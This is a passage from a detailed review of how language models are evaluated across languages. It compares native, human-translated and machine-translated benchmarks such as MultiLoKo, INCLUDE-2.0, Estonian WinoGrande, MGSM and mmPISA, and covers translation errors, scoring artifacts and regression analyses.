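| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.9 | 24.2 ± 4.2 | 0.8 ± 2.9 |
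| Llama 3.1 70B Chat | 21.7 | 0.5 ± 1.6 | −3.3 ± 3.3 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 21.6 | −2.2 ± 3.0 | −0.7 ± 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.7 | 2.5 ± 2.1 | −2.3 ± 2.7 |

The scores come from half the questions, 250 per language, and the ranges are two standard errors across languages. Two more models, the chat versions of Mixtral and Qwen2.5, scored 10.1% and 2.5% and had negative mother tongue effects.

### Claude's 24 points and other effects of answer format

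Claude 3.5 Sonnet's mother tongue effect of 24 points comes from the format of its answers rather than its knowledge. The scoring program accepts only an exact match with a listed answer, and Claude wrote out its reasoning when the question was in English but not in other languages. It scored 4.8% on questions that English speakers had written. Its results in the table imply a score of about 3% on the local questions in English, compared with about 31% for GPT-4o. Hupkes and Bogoychev identified the problem and left Claude out of their analysis of the effect, but a reader who sees only the table could conclude that Claude has the strongest local knowledge of the models tested.

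Milder versions of the fault could affect other chat models. GPT-4o and Gemini often put "answer is" before their English answers, and the researchers had to remove it. Any formatting oddities they missed in English would inflate the mother tongue effect. But the two base Llama models, which have no chat training and follow the format well, also show positive effects, so format can't explain the whole advantage of the local language.

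Spelling is another possible cause. Names are the most common kind of answer, and a Khmer or Russian name may have several English spellings, while the list of accepted answers may contain only one. The researchers also tried measures that give credit for partial matches and found no new patterns, so this is less of a concern. *MultiLoKo*'s results also agree with those of other tests. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) found that GPT and Gemini answered factual questions better in the original language than in English translation, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did the same on CulturALL's reasoning questions.

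The choice of facts probably matters too. Every *MultiLoKo* question was based on a local Wikipedia page about something little known abroad, so training data probably contains more about it in the local language. This may be why models did better in the local language on *MultiLoKo* but not on *GeoMLAMA*. A local singer may have a page in Swedish, whereas people rarely write in Swahili about what Kenyans usually eat. The mother tongue effect is therefore an estimate for facts that local people write about, not for local knowledge in general.

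The average effect of 6 points is also the net result of many differences in both directions. Of the questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash answered correctly in at least one of the two languages, it answered only 46% correctly in both. That works out to roughly 20 of every 100 local questions answered correctly in both languages, 14 only in the local language and 8 only in English. A user who asks in just one of the languages will therefore miss some facts that the model gives correctly in the other.

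### Average locality effects near zero

The locality effect averages less than 1 point for the three best models, but it varies widely between languages. It ranges from −21 to 15 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, from −22 to 14 for GPT-4o and from −13 to 17 for Llama 3.1 405B. Translated English questions therefore seem as good as local ones for measuring a model's ability on average across other languages, but they are not as good for measuring its ability in a single language.

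The published ranges for the averages imply that, for these three models, the effect varies between languages with a standard deviation of 7 to 9 points. With 250 questions of each kind, chance alone would produce about 4 points. Most of the variation is therefore real, but the positive and negative effects cancel out in the average.

It is less clear what the variation means, because the local questions may be easier in one language than in another. Tagalog had the second-highest average score of all 31 languages, and Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that its questions were simpler. If so, the locality effect would count that difference in difficulty as a difference in local knowledge. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) calls the comparisons in *MultiLoKo* descriptive, and the possible differences in difficulty are a good reason to read them that way.

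The English versions of the local questions help distinguish languages with difficult questions from languages the models read poorly. In a ranking of languages from easiest to hardest, the Bengali questions moved from 26th to 4th when the models received them in English, and the Hindi questions moved from 14th to 5th. The facts were evidently not obscure, so the models probably had trouble with the languages. Scoring errors could again be part of the cause. The researchers discovered late that their scoring program did not remove Urdu punctuation, which had lowered the scores of GPT-4o and Gemini. Hindi and Bengali also have their own full stop, and the same fault in those languages would look like poor reading.

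Every model scored lower on average with machine translations than with human translations of the same questions. With Google's translations, Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 4.4 points, GPT-4o 4.5 and Llama 3.1 405B 5.8. The loss was over 20 points in some languages, but in Russian, Swedish and Urdu the models tended to score higher on the machine versions. The ranking of the models hardly changed. But scores on two translations of the same questions can evidently differ by as much as the mother tongue effect, so a large share of any such effect measured with machine translations is likely to be noise.

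### Newer models and a control with neutral questions

*MultiLoKo* and the Dual Evaluation Framework show how much better a model does on local facts in the local language. They don't include questions whose answers are the same everywhere, which would show how much of the difference comes from the translation or from the language itself. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, provide this control. They collected over 220,000 multiple-choice questions, many from school, university and licensing exams, in 91 languages. GPT-5.5 translated each one into English and sorted them into four types:

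- neutral questions, such as physics problems
- questions whose answer depends on the country, such as the voting age
- questions about widely documented facts, such as major events in a country's history
- questions about facts that appear mainly in local sources, such as traditional instruments

| Original language minus English, points | Neutral | Depends on country | Widely documented | Mainly local sources |
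|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.6 | 8.0 | 4.7 | 11.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.0 | 8.2 | 1.1 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −1.1 | 0.4 | −1.0 | 6.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −1.2 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | −4.8 | −1.8 | −6.4 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −10.1 | −3.7 | −7.6 | −0.3 |

On facts from local sources, strong models did much better in the original language, while Llama 3.1 70B did equally well in both. But Llama scored 10 points lower on neutral questions in the original language, so it too did relatively better on local facts in that language. The interaction (here, the last column minus the first) is between 5 and 10 points for these seven models and positive for all 23 that Romanou and colleagues tested. The weakest models provide little evidence, since they score only slightly above the 25% guessing rate on local facts.

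Gemini is unlikely to understand physics better in 90 other languages than in English, so its 5.6-point advantage on neutral questions (first column) more likely comes from errors in the English translations or from exam questions it had already seen in the original language. If these effects are equally large on all questions, only 6.3 of its 11.9 points on local facts reflect better access to knowledge. The true figure may be lower still, because the name of a folk instrument is harder to translate than a physics problem.

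The second column may also reflect the loss of a hint about the country, as in CulturALL. If the translations don't name the country, that loss could explain why Claude Opus 4.7 scores 8.2 points higher in the original language on such questions but only about 1 point higher on widely documented facts.

Zhang and colleagues found an interaction in the same direction with other questions. Their KnowledgeGap was positive in 98% of the model-language combinations they charted. In Telugu and Nepali, for example, the models did worse than in English on both kinds of question, but by 1.22 log-odds on neutral questions and only 0.27 on local ones. Where a model came from also mattered. On local questions, models from China gained 0.79 from being asked in Chinese, and models from the United Arab Emirates gained 0.94 from Arabic. Zhang and colleagues conclude that local languages often give better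 access to local knowledge, but that the models' weak command of those languages hides this in the raw scores.

On neutral questions, however, the results of *The Masked Advantage* and *INCLUDE-2.0* conflict. In *The Masked Advantage*, no model did better in any local language than in English. The average disadvantage was 0.79 in log-odds, which would turn a score of 80% in English into about 64%. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, models of about the same age did slightly better outside English, although the test includes many languages with less text online. The direction of translation is a likely reason. *The Masked Advantage* took its neutral questions from an English benchmark, while *INCLUDE-2.0* took them from local exams. In both, strong models did better in the language the questions were originally written in, perhaps because translation adds errors or because the models had seen the originals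 in training. Either would inflate the KnowledgeGap, which compares questions translated in opposite directions. *INCLUDE-2.0* avoids this bias because all its questions were first written in the local language, so its smaller estimate for strong models, 5 to 8 points, is more trustworthy.

### Facts that models lack in both languages

Asking a question in another language can't help if the model doesn't know the fact. Even in the original languages, the four commercial models in *INCLUDE-2.0* scored 14.5 points lower on facts from local sources than on widely documented ones. Romanou and colleagues also found that the questions that models failed in both languages were concentrated in certain countries.

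In BLEnD, GPT-4 often answered questions about food in West Java with *seblak*, one of the region's best-known dishes, regardless of the occasion. Nearly half of its wrong answers about Ethiopia that annotators examined were stereotypes of this kind. Most of the wrong answers about North Korea described life in South Korea.

*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) separates cultural knowledge from command of the language by grading longer answers on both. When the questions were in Igbo instead of English, six of eight models showed no significant change in the accuracy or richness of their cultural content, but five wrote noticeably worse. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash showed more cultural knowledge in Igbo. Most of these models would need more information about Igbo life, not just better Igbo, to improve the content of their answers.

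## The same questions translated by people and by machines

Testing a model on two translations of the same questions shows how much its score depends on the translation. On Hupkes and Bogoychev's factual questions, every model scored lower on average with Google's translation than with the human one, but studies of reasoning questions have found effects in different directions. Machine translation lowered scores on short Estonian puzzles, made almost no difference on school test questions in 43 languages, and raised scores in every comparison of a paired test from November 2026.

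### Estonian WinoGrande in three versions

WinoGrande is a set of about 44,000 short English puzzles that test common sense. In one of them, a door opened more loudly than a window because "the _ had less grease on its hinges", and the solver has to choose "door" or "window" for the blank. People get 94% right, and guessing gives 50%.

*Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues, 2025) compared the 1,767 English test puzzles with one human and two machine translations. A master's student in translation studies and a professional translator produced the human version together. They gave all the characters Estonian names and adapted other cultural details in 53 puzzles, for example changing a cactus in the desert to a juniper on an island. They also corrected 89 puzzles that were ambiguous in English or had the wrong answer marked as right.

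GPT-4o made one machine translation from a short prompt. GPT-4.1 made the other from a detailed prompt that included sample translations, warnings about the faults of the first version, and a list of Estonian names in all 14 grammatical cases.

| Average accuracy, % | English | Human translation | Machine, short prompt | Machine, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Closed models (5)** | 88.2 | 87.8 | 81.4 | 81.1 |
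| **Larger open models (4)** | 80.3 | 74.8 | 68.9 | 69.6 |
| **Small open models (3)** | 55.7 | 55.7 | 54.8 | 54.0 |

The closed models, which include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored only 0.4 points lower on the human translation than in English, but about 7 points lower on either machine translation. A developer who had only a machine translation would conclude that these models reason clearly worse in Estonian. The detailed prompt hardly helped, even when a newer model did the translating. The small models scored too close to chance to show much of an effect.

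### Why models did better on the human translation

The human translation differs from the machine translations in both wording and content, so the higher scores on it could come from better Estonian or from details that suit Estonia. They could also come from the corrections, because repairing a broken puzzle would raise scores in any language.

Ojastu and colleagues published the four larger open models' scores on each of these groups of puzzles. The last column below multiplies each group's difference by its share of the puzzles, leaving out eight that two annotators both found undecidable. The machine translation is the one produced with the detailed prompt.

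| Puzzles | Number | Human, % | Machine, % | Contribution to the difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Corrected** | 89 | 73.0 | 44.9 | 1.4 |
| **Culturally adapted** | 53 | 80.7 | 78.5 | 0.1 |
| **Meaning changed by the machine** | 191 | 73.4 | 64.3 | 1.0 |
| **Meaning kept by the machine** | 1,426 | 74.8 | 71.5 | 2.7 |

The cultural adaptations account for almost none of the 5.2-point difference. The same is probably true of local names, because the detailed prompt also asked for them. The corrections account for more than a quarter of the difference, and that part doesn't measure the quality of the machine's Estonian.

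About half comes from puzzles whose meaning machine translation preserved. The team did not check these puzzles for grammar or naturalness, so the cause is uncertain, but wrong case endings may be one. In a puzzle about water spilled on a remote control, the short-prompt version gave *vesi*, the dictionary form of "water", where the sentence needed *vee*. The detailed prompt corrected this error but may have missed others.

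With the short prompt, the machine translation changed the meaning of 246 of the 1,617 puzzles that were neither adapted nor corrected, or 15.2%. With the detailed prompt, it changed 191, or 11.8%. For example, the Estonian version of one puzzle has a cat biting a dog instead of a dog biting a cat. The four models scored 66.1% on the 246 altered puzzles and 77.9% on the human translations of the same puzzles. They would have scored about 50% if the changes had made the puzzles meaningless, so many altered puzzles must have had enough meaning left to identify the right answer. The person who judged the changes had also made the human translation, and an independent judge might have classified some puzzles differently.

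The corrections also distort the comparison with English, because the English test kept its faulty puzzles. On the 89 corrected or adapted puzzles, the open models scored 56.5% in English and 73.0% in the human Estonian version. Without those puzzles, the open models' drop in accuracy from English to Estonian grows from 5.5 points to 6.6. If the closed models gained as much from the corrections, their drop was about 1.3 points, not 0.4.

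A poor translation can also make a puzzle easier. In one puzzle, a girl eats less beans than meat because one of the two "made her full". The machine translation into Estonian uses a singular verb, which rules out the beans and reveals the answer. The human translators rephrased the sentence to remove the clue. Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev (2026), in *Recovered in Translation*, warn that adjective endings can reveal the answer in the same way in languages with grammatical gender. They recommend translating a question and its answer options in a single prompt. In Global-MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions in 42 languages, the questions and answer options were translated separately, and people corrected only about a fifth of the machine's output.

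### The cost of a single translation error

*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence from five English benchmarks translated by DeepL, a commercial translation system. The analysis controlled for whether a language model had solved the English question and whether the English itself was faulty. A translation error was associated with a drop in accuracy of about 6 to 8 points, or 6 to 11 points on questions the model could solve in English.

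Some of the errors are easy to overlook. A French version of a question about whether an act is morally wrong used *faux*, which means factually false. A Danish science question referred to stopping time instead of stopping distance. A Slovenian maths problem changed feet to metres without converting the numbers.

The translation errors may do more harm than the study measured. The researchers used language models to find the errors, and even the best model, GPT-5.2, found only 44% of the passages that professional translators had marked. Questions with undetected errors were counted as error-free, which makes the errors look less harmful.

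Even so, errors of this size have a limited effect on a whole test. If 15% of questions contain an error and accuracy on those questions drops by 7 points, the overall score falls by about 1 point. The altered puzzles contributed about the same amount in Estonian. Thellmann and colleagues found that errors changed models' scores but hardly changed their ranking. Errors do more damage when they change the right answer, as they often do in maths problems.

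### How far corrections shrank the gap on MGSM

MGSM's professional translators made many errors of that kind. In one problem, a seller rounds prices to the nearest dollar in the English version but rounds them all up in the German. The repairs by Peter and colleagues almost closed GPT-5's French gap, but French was an extreme case. The table averages their results over all ten languages other than English.

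| English minus average of ten languages, points | Published questions, usual script | Published questions, better script | Corrected questions, better script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4 | 4.2 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.5 |
| GPT OSS 20B | 9.6 | 8.5 | 3.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 14.0 | 9.5 | 5.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.6 | 9.3 | 6.8 |

For the three strongest models, most of the gap comes from the faulty questions, and almost none remains after the repairs. A gap of 4 to 7 points remains for the smaller models. The script made the most difference for Gemma 3 27B, which often answered Bengali problems in Bengali numerals. Once the script could read them, the model's Bengali score on the published questions rose from 45.2% to 86.4%.

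The repairs probably did more than remove errors. The corrected test mixes human translations with new ones by Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the team had another Gemini model classify the changes, the largest group made the wording clearer or more precise, and the second largest corrected wrong numbers. A clearer question is easier even for a model that could have understood the old one, so some of the improvement may come from simpler language.

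The English test contained errors too. One problem says that Adrien earned 30% more than Lylah and asks for their combined salary years later, which comes to about $99,077. The answer key has $95,200, because the writer evidently meant that Lylah earned 30% less than Adrien. A good translation keeps this error, so a model that reasons correctly is marked wrong in every language.

Some translation errors are easy to find. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) compares the numbers that appear in nine translations of the same maths problem. This check turned up a problem about vacant apartments whose official answer no reader could reach from the Chinese version. It can't catch an omitted "not", because the numbers stay the same.

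### Translation quality and cultural fit in African languages

A test can be translated accurately and still be unsuitable. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a review of Icelandic tests, criticizes a machine-translated set of American school science questions for both its translation and its content. One version of a question was only half translated and had the wrong Icelandic word for "protist". The review also questions whether American school science is a suitable test of a model's Icelandic, since nobody would give Icelandic pupils the same questions without adapting them.

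*Bridging the Gap* (Alhanai, Kasumovic and colleagues, 2024), an older study, rated the two problems separately. It used new translations of WinoGrande into eight African languages and existing versions in Afrikaans, Xhosa and Zulu. For the new translations, a translator translated each item, a second person corrected it, and two evaluators rated the result. The share of items that needed correction ranged from 4.9% in Sesotho to 65.3% in Shona. After correction, both evaluators rated only 0.2% of items completely wrong.

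The evaluators also judged whether a typical native speaker might find the sentence "strange, incoherent, or disrespectful". The team counted an item as culturally appropriate if its translation was at least understandable and both evaluators called the sentence typical. This was true of 74.2% of the items. Another 20.6% were understandable but inappropriate.

GPT-4o, the best model tested, scored 3.3 points higher on appropriate items than on inappropriate ones, averaged over the 11 languages. Appropriate items might simply be easier, so the researchers subtracted the same difference on the English versions, which left an average advantage of 3.0 points. In the 2×2 design, this is an interaction, because the drop in score from English to the other language is 3 points larger when the content doesn't suit the culture.

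The evidence for the interaction is weak. Its estimated size ranges from −2.3 points in Igbo to 15.6 in Sepedi, and without Sepedi the average falls to 1.7. Each language has only about 360 inappropriate test items, so chance can move its result by several points. The two ratings may also overlap, because a sentence could be rated understandable despite containing mistakes, and a clumsy sentence may well strike a reader as strange. Poor translation could therefore explain part of the lower score on "inappropriate" items.

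Even if culture caused the whole 3-point difference, inappropriate items would explain little of the language gap. GPT-4o scored 83.9% in English and averaged 64.8% in the African languages, a difference of 19.1 points. Inappropriate items make up about a fifth of the usable ones, so removing their 3-point disadvantage would raise the average by less than 1 point. The language itself had a much larger effect. GPT-4o scored 79.7% in Afrikaans but only 50.2% in Bambara, no better than guessing. Most of the other models were close to guessing in nearly every African language, so their scores could not show an effect of either culture or translation.

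### PISA questions in 43 languages

The PISA questions in *mmPISA-bench* have unusually careful official translations, because countries use the tests to compare their pupils. The benchmark pairs each official translation of its 11 maths and 14 reading multiple-choice questions with one by Google Translate. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models at five levels of reasoning effort and asked every question five times.

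| Average accuracy over 43 languages, % | Claude, human | Claude, machine | GPT-5.1, human | GPT-5.1, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 87.5 | 87.5 | 78.9 | 79.8 |
| No reasoning, prompt repeated | 86.6 | 87.0 | 84.2 | 85.5 |
| Low effort | 94.6 | 95.5 | 93.7 | 94.3 |
| Medium effort | 96.2 | 96.6 | 94.7 | 94.9 |
| High effort | 96.6 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 96.1 |

Scores on the machine translations were equal or slightly higher in every row, by about half a point on average. A gain that small could come from one of the 25 questions being solved in five more languages. The result rules out a large average loss from machine translation on these questions, but it doesn't show that Google translates better than PISA's translators.

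Reasoning effort mattered far more. GPT-5.1 scored 16.8 points higher on the human translations with high effort than with no reasoning, and low effort alone accounted for 14.8 of those points. The Claude figures do not isolate this effect. Claude Opus 4.5 has no setting without reasoning, so the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced it in the first two rows. Claude's instructions also told it to write its reasoning inside tags. Under "no reasoning", Haiku produced about 525 tokens per answer, more than Opus did at high effort, while GPT-5.1 produced about 11.

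More reasoning only slightly narrowed the gap between languages. On the human translations, GPT-5.1's scores in its best and worst languages were 11.2 points apart without reasoning and 9.6 points apart at high effort. With only 25 questions, a 10-point gap is two or three questions, so the ranking of individual languages means little. English was not consistently ahead. Without reasoning, GPT-5.1 scored 76.8% in English, below its average of 78.9%.

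Most of the questions were also too easy to reveal a difference between translations. On the ten easiest, both models scored over 99% in either version. The nine hardest are a better test, and there too scores were higher on the machine versions, by about 1 point for GPT-5.1 and half a point for Claude.

The contrast with Estonian WinoGrande is probably due to the kind of text. A PISA reading question comes with a passage that often gives a reader several ways to work out what an awkward phrase means. A WinoGrande puzzle is only a sentence or two, so one wrong word ending or reversed action can spoil it. PISA's developers also check from the start that their questions can be translated, whereas WinoGrande's writers only had to make theirs work in English.

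The published results for the machine versions are averages over all 43 languages, so they don't show how the models did on the machine-translated English items.

*Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) also finds no significant difference between two versions of a test, but it compares only a machine translation with a human-edited version of that translation. An edited translation keeps much of the machine's wording, so the result is little evidence of how models handle text that a person translated from scratch.

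### Higher scores on machine translations

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that machine translation can raise scores. The researchers tested 25 open models that developers had fine-tuned to give a probability for each answer option, for uses such as filtering harmful requests. Every model answered the same items in English, in the benchmark's own human translation, and in a language model's new translation from the English.

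The items came from two benchmarks. Belebele has questions about short passages, and XNLI has questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The Belebele items were in 13 languages and the XNLI items in ten, with up to 100 items per language. The table shows six of the 23 comparisons.

| Average accuracy, % | English | Human translation | Model translation | Gain from model translation, points (95% interval) |
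|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Belebele, Tamil** | 98.8 | 83.5 | 92.6 | 9.0 (4.8 to 13.7) |
| **Belebele, Hindi** | 98.8 | 90.2 | 97.6 | 7.4 (3.5 to 11.8) |
| **Belebele, Swahili** | 98.8 | 95.0 | 98.1 | 3.1 (0.0 to 6.8) |
| **Belebele, German** | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.0 | 0.1 (−1.0 to 1.2) |
| **XNLI, Vietnamese** | 91.2 | 76.8 | 86.2 | 9.4 (3.2 to 15.6) |
| **XNLI, Spanish** | 91.2 | 86.4 | 86.8 | 0.5 (−4.3 to 5.0) |

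Average accuracy was higher on the model's translation than on the human translation in all 23 comparisons, and 12 of the differences were statistically significant. Averaged over the languages, the models scored 4.7 points below English on the human translation of Belebele and 1.1 points below on the model's translation. On XNLI, the gaps were 10.0 and 4.1 points. The Belebele gap in Tamil was 15.3 points on the human translation but only 6.2 on the model's.

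Using the same items rules out that the model happened to translate easier questions. But the test covers only two benchmarks and one translating model. The 25 models tested are also not very diverse, since almost all are based on one of three models from Google and Alibaba. In the wider study, the eight built on Alibaba's Qwen3.8 lost 15.4 points in Tamil, while the 13 built on Google's Gemma 4 lost 4.0. The average Tamil deficit therefore depends heavily on which models are in the sample.

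The wider study also shows why "machine translation" is too broad a category. Across all tasks, the models scored 4.1 points below their English scores on human translations, 5.3 points below on machine translations made by the benchmarks' developers, and only 0.6 points below on the new translations by a language model. These three groups contain different tasks and languages, so comparisons between them are less strict than the paired ones. Even so, errors from an older translation system can evidently make a test look harder than a human translation would, while a newer model's translation can make it look easier.

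### Fewer errors or more English

Du and colleagues suggest that a language model's translation stays close to the English source and is therefore easier for the models under test. A Tamil speaker might reorder a sentence, use an idiom or pick a word with no exact English equivalent. A machine is more likely to keep the English word order and choose the most predictable word. A model trained mainly on English text can handle machine-translated Tamil better than the Tamil people write, so the translated test can overstate the model's command of Tamil. Thellmann and colleagues cite earlier work that found such overestimates, especially for languages with little text online.

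Alternatively, the human translations may contain more errors than the language model's. The human versions of MGSM show that this is possible even with professional translators. Both explanations predict higher scores on the model's translation, but they differ on which translation would mislead a developer. Errors in the human translation would make the drop in scores from English look too large, while a machine translation too close to English would make it look too small.

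The pattern across languages suggests that errors explain at least part of the gain. If closeness to English were the only cause, the gain should be largest in the languages the models know least. Tamil fits this, but Swahili and Vietnamese don't. Over all tasks, the models lost 7.3 points in Swahili and only 2.6 in Vietnamese. Yet on XNLI, the model's translation raised the Vietnamese score by 9.4 points and the Swahili score by only 4.4. Something may be wrong with the Vietnamese version of XNLI in particular. But with about 100 items per language, these gains are too uncertain to settle the question.

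Native speakers could help separate the two causes by answering the human-translated items without seeing the English. If they fail the same items as the models, the translation is probably faulty. If they answer correctly, the models have trouble with ordinary Tamil or Vietnamese. In a second test, an editor would rewrite the machine translation to sound natural without changing its meaning, and native speakers would confirm that the answers were still clear. If the models' scores then fell, the machine translation's closeness to English had been helping them.

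## Native exams compared with translated ones by regression

All the tests of translation so far compared versions of the same questions, but many languages have no matched versions. A developer may have only a translated American benchmark and a national exam with no questions in common, and must decide whether the benchmark can replace the exam. *Gold vs. Translation*, published in October 2026 by Klaudia-Doris Thellmann and four colleagues, uses statistical controls where matched versions are missing.

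The translated benchmark is MMLU, a set of English multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, in translations by DeepL. The team paired it with seven native tests in five Nordic and Baltic languages:

- Skolprov, 545 questions from the Swedish university entrance exam and from licensing exams for doctors, dentists, audiologists and pharmacists
- SwedishFacts, about 1,300 short-answer questions on Swedish public figures and sports events
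- Exam-ET, from Estonian school exams
- the Danish citizenship and residence tests
- NRK-Quiz, from Norway's public broadcaster
- the Estonian and Lithuanian parts of INCLUDE, the predecessor of *INCLUDE-2.0*

The team ran 29 open models on every pairing, the largest with over 300 times as many parameters as the smallest.

### Two regressions and the variance between them

A simple check is whether two tests rank the models alike. The team measured this with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation equal to the share of model pairs that the tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau is .89 for Skolprov and translated MMLU, so they order about 95% of pairs the same way. For SwedishFacts it is .51, or about 75% of pairs.

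High agreement is easy to get when the models differ so much in size, because a tiny model will do badly on any exam. The team therefore fitted two regressions for each native test. A regression predicts one number from a weighted sum of others, with weights chosen to fit the data as closely as possible:

- baseline: native score = *a* + *b*₁ × log(model size) + *b*₂ × Belebele score
- extended: native score = *a* + *b*₁ × log(model size) + *b*₂ × Belebele score + *b*₃ × translated MMLU score

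Belebele, the set of questions about short passages, measures how well a model reads the language. The added variance is the extra share of the variation between the 29 models' scores that the extended regression explains beyond the baseline. For Skolprov, size and Belebele explain .856 of the variation, and adding translated MMLU raises this to .984, an increase of .128. The weight *b*₃ is 1.06, so if two models have the same size and Belebele score but one scores 10 points higher on translated MMLU, the regression predicts that it will score about 10.6 points higher on Skolprov. For SwedishFacts, the predicted difference is only 1.4 points, which is not significant (p = .242).

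| Native test | Rank correlation | Baseline variance | Added variance | Added, as % of what the baseline left | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Skolprov** | .89 | .856 | .128 | 89 | robust |
| **INCLUDE, Lithuanian** | .87 | .890 | .076 | 69 | robust |
| **NRK-Quiz** | .85 | .934 | .041 | 62 | robust |
| **Exam-ET** | .88 | .954 | .024 | 53 | robust |
| **INCLUDE, Estonian** | .72 | .818 | .059 | 32 | marginal |
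| **Danish citizenship** | .82 | .951 | .009 | 18 | marginal |
| **SwedishFacts** | .51 | .353 | .035 | 5 | null |

Added variance is a poor measure for comparing the tests because it cannot exceed the variance that the baseline leaves unexplained. SwedishFacts has a larger added variance than Exam-ET, but its result is null while Exam-ET's is robust. The fifth column, calculated from the team's partial correlations, corrects for this limit.

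Translated MMLU can also predict the native test well and still have a marginal result in the regression. Size and Belebele alone account for 95% of the variation on the Danish citizenship tests, which leaves little for any third predictor to add. On SwedishFacts, all three predictors together account for only 39%.

### Dropping one model family at a time

Models from one developer often share training data, so the 29 models are not fully independent. The team refitted each regression 17 times, leaving out a different model family each time. It also repeated the analysis on 5,000 random resamples of the models to get an interval for *b*₃. A result counts as robust if *b*₃ is significant with all the models included, its interval excludes zero, and it stays positive and significant in all 17 refits.

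Four pairings passed. The Danish result was no longer significant without the Cohere, Llama or Qwen models, and the Estonian INCLUDE result was no longer significant without Qwen. The Estonian INCLUDE test also has the noisiest scores, because it has only 224 questions. SwedishFacts was not significant in any refit.

The null result for SwedishFacts is not definitive. Its correlation with translated MMLU, controlling for model size and Belebele scores, is .23, and with 29 models the 95% interval is about −.16 to .56. The whole interval is far below Skolprov's .94, but it includes the Danish value of .43, and its upper end is just below Estonian INCLUDE's .57.

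The controls may also not fully capture a model's general strength. Two models of equal size can differ greatly in the quality of their training, and strong models may all score near the maximum on Belebele. Translated MMLU might then predict Skolprov only because it reflects this remaining strength. To check this, the team also controlled for each model's score on the English MMLU questions. Six of the seven pairings remained significant, so translated scores help to predict native ones even after accounting for English scores. The result for SwedishFacts was mixed, with a p-value of .092 but an interval for *b*₃ that just excluded zero.

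Even a perfect regression would not fill in the 2×2 table, because it describes how scores vary between models, while the effect of language is a difference between two scores of the same model. If translation errors lowered every model's score by 10 points, only the constant *a* would change, and the predictions would be just as accurate.

*XL-SafetyBench* (2026), which tested ten leading models in ten languages for safety and cultural sensitivity, comes closer to comparing each model with itself. Its regressions gave each model its own baseline and controlled for the model's Global-MMLU accuracy in each language. Adding a baseline for each language increased the explained variance in cultural sensitivity by .091, so general ability can't account for all the differences between languages. From English to Hindi, average Global-MMLU accuracy fell only from 89.2% to 84.9%, while the cultural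 sensitivity score fell from 69.5% to 37.7%. But the benchmark ties its scenarios to particular countries, so the remaining differences could be due to the content as well as the language.

### Local content and open answers in SwedishFacts

The Skolprov and SwedishFacts comparisons use the same language, models, translated test and controls, so the difference in their results must come from the native tests themselves. Skolprov overlaps heavily with MMLU, since 465 of its 545 questions are on medicine, maths or physics. SwedishFacts tests local knowledge, such as what brand of bike Stig Johansson rides in the Vätternrundan cycling event. *Gold vs. Translation* concludes that translated tests are good substitutes where the native test covers similar material and less reliable for local knowledge.

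SwedishFacts is also the only one of the seven tests without answer options, and this could produce the same contrast. Kunz (2025) built it and tested nine open models in *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Sweden-Related Factual Knowledge*. Her main measure counted an answer as right if it contained the expected words, and no model got much more than a quarter of the questions right. This scoring rewards long answers. Asked about Sven-Göran Eriksson's occupation, Llama 3 8B correctly called him a football coach, added several teams he had never coached, and still got full credit. The scoring also penalizes a model for answering in the wrong language. A version of Llama that AI Sweden had trained further on Scandinavian text always answered in Swedish. It scored 23.1% on the Swedish questions and 13.0% on their English translations, although many of its answers to the English questions may have been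 correct.

Habits like these vary from model to model and have little to do with model size, Belebele or MMLU. They would weaken every predictor, which is what happened. Format can also change how far apart two models are. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the right option for 87.0% and 97.2% of the same 59 questions. When they had to explain the answer, only 2.3% and 26.0% of their explanations were fully correct. (Writing an explanation is harder than naming a bike brand, so the effect on SwedishFacts may be smaller.)

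*Gold vs. Translation* acknowledges that it can't separate content from format. As evidence for content, it notes that the more local of the six multiple-choice tests show less added variance, and that SwedishFacts lies close to this trend. But the trend is not significant, and it relies on added variance, which is small for the Norwegian and Danish tests partly because their baselines are so high.

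NRK-Quiz is better evidence, and it suggests that format is the main reason for the weak link between translated MMLU and SwedishFacts. The team classed 86% of NRK-Quiz questions as culturally sensitive, compared with 98% for SwedishFacts, and Norwegian is closely related to Swedish. Yet translated MMLU accounts for 62% of what the baseline left unexplained on NRK-Quiz and only 5% on SwedishFacts. If local content were the main problem, the figure for NRK-Quiz should also be low. The Danish tests, which are 95% culturally sensitive, fall in between at 18%, so content may still matter. A researcher could settle the question by writing three wrong options for each SwedishFacts question and running the 29 models again. If the link with translated MMLU became strong, the original format had caused the weak one.

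### Culturally sensitive questions in Global-MMLU

The counts of culturally sensitive questions follow a scheme from Global-MMLU. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2025), in *Global MMLU*, had 200 annotators review 2,850 English MMLU questions, 50 from each subject. For each question, they marked whether a correct answer required any of three kinds of knowledge:

- cultural, such as a group's beliefs, customs or art
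- geographic, such as voting behaviour in the United States
- dialect, such as what a "Mom & Pop" business is

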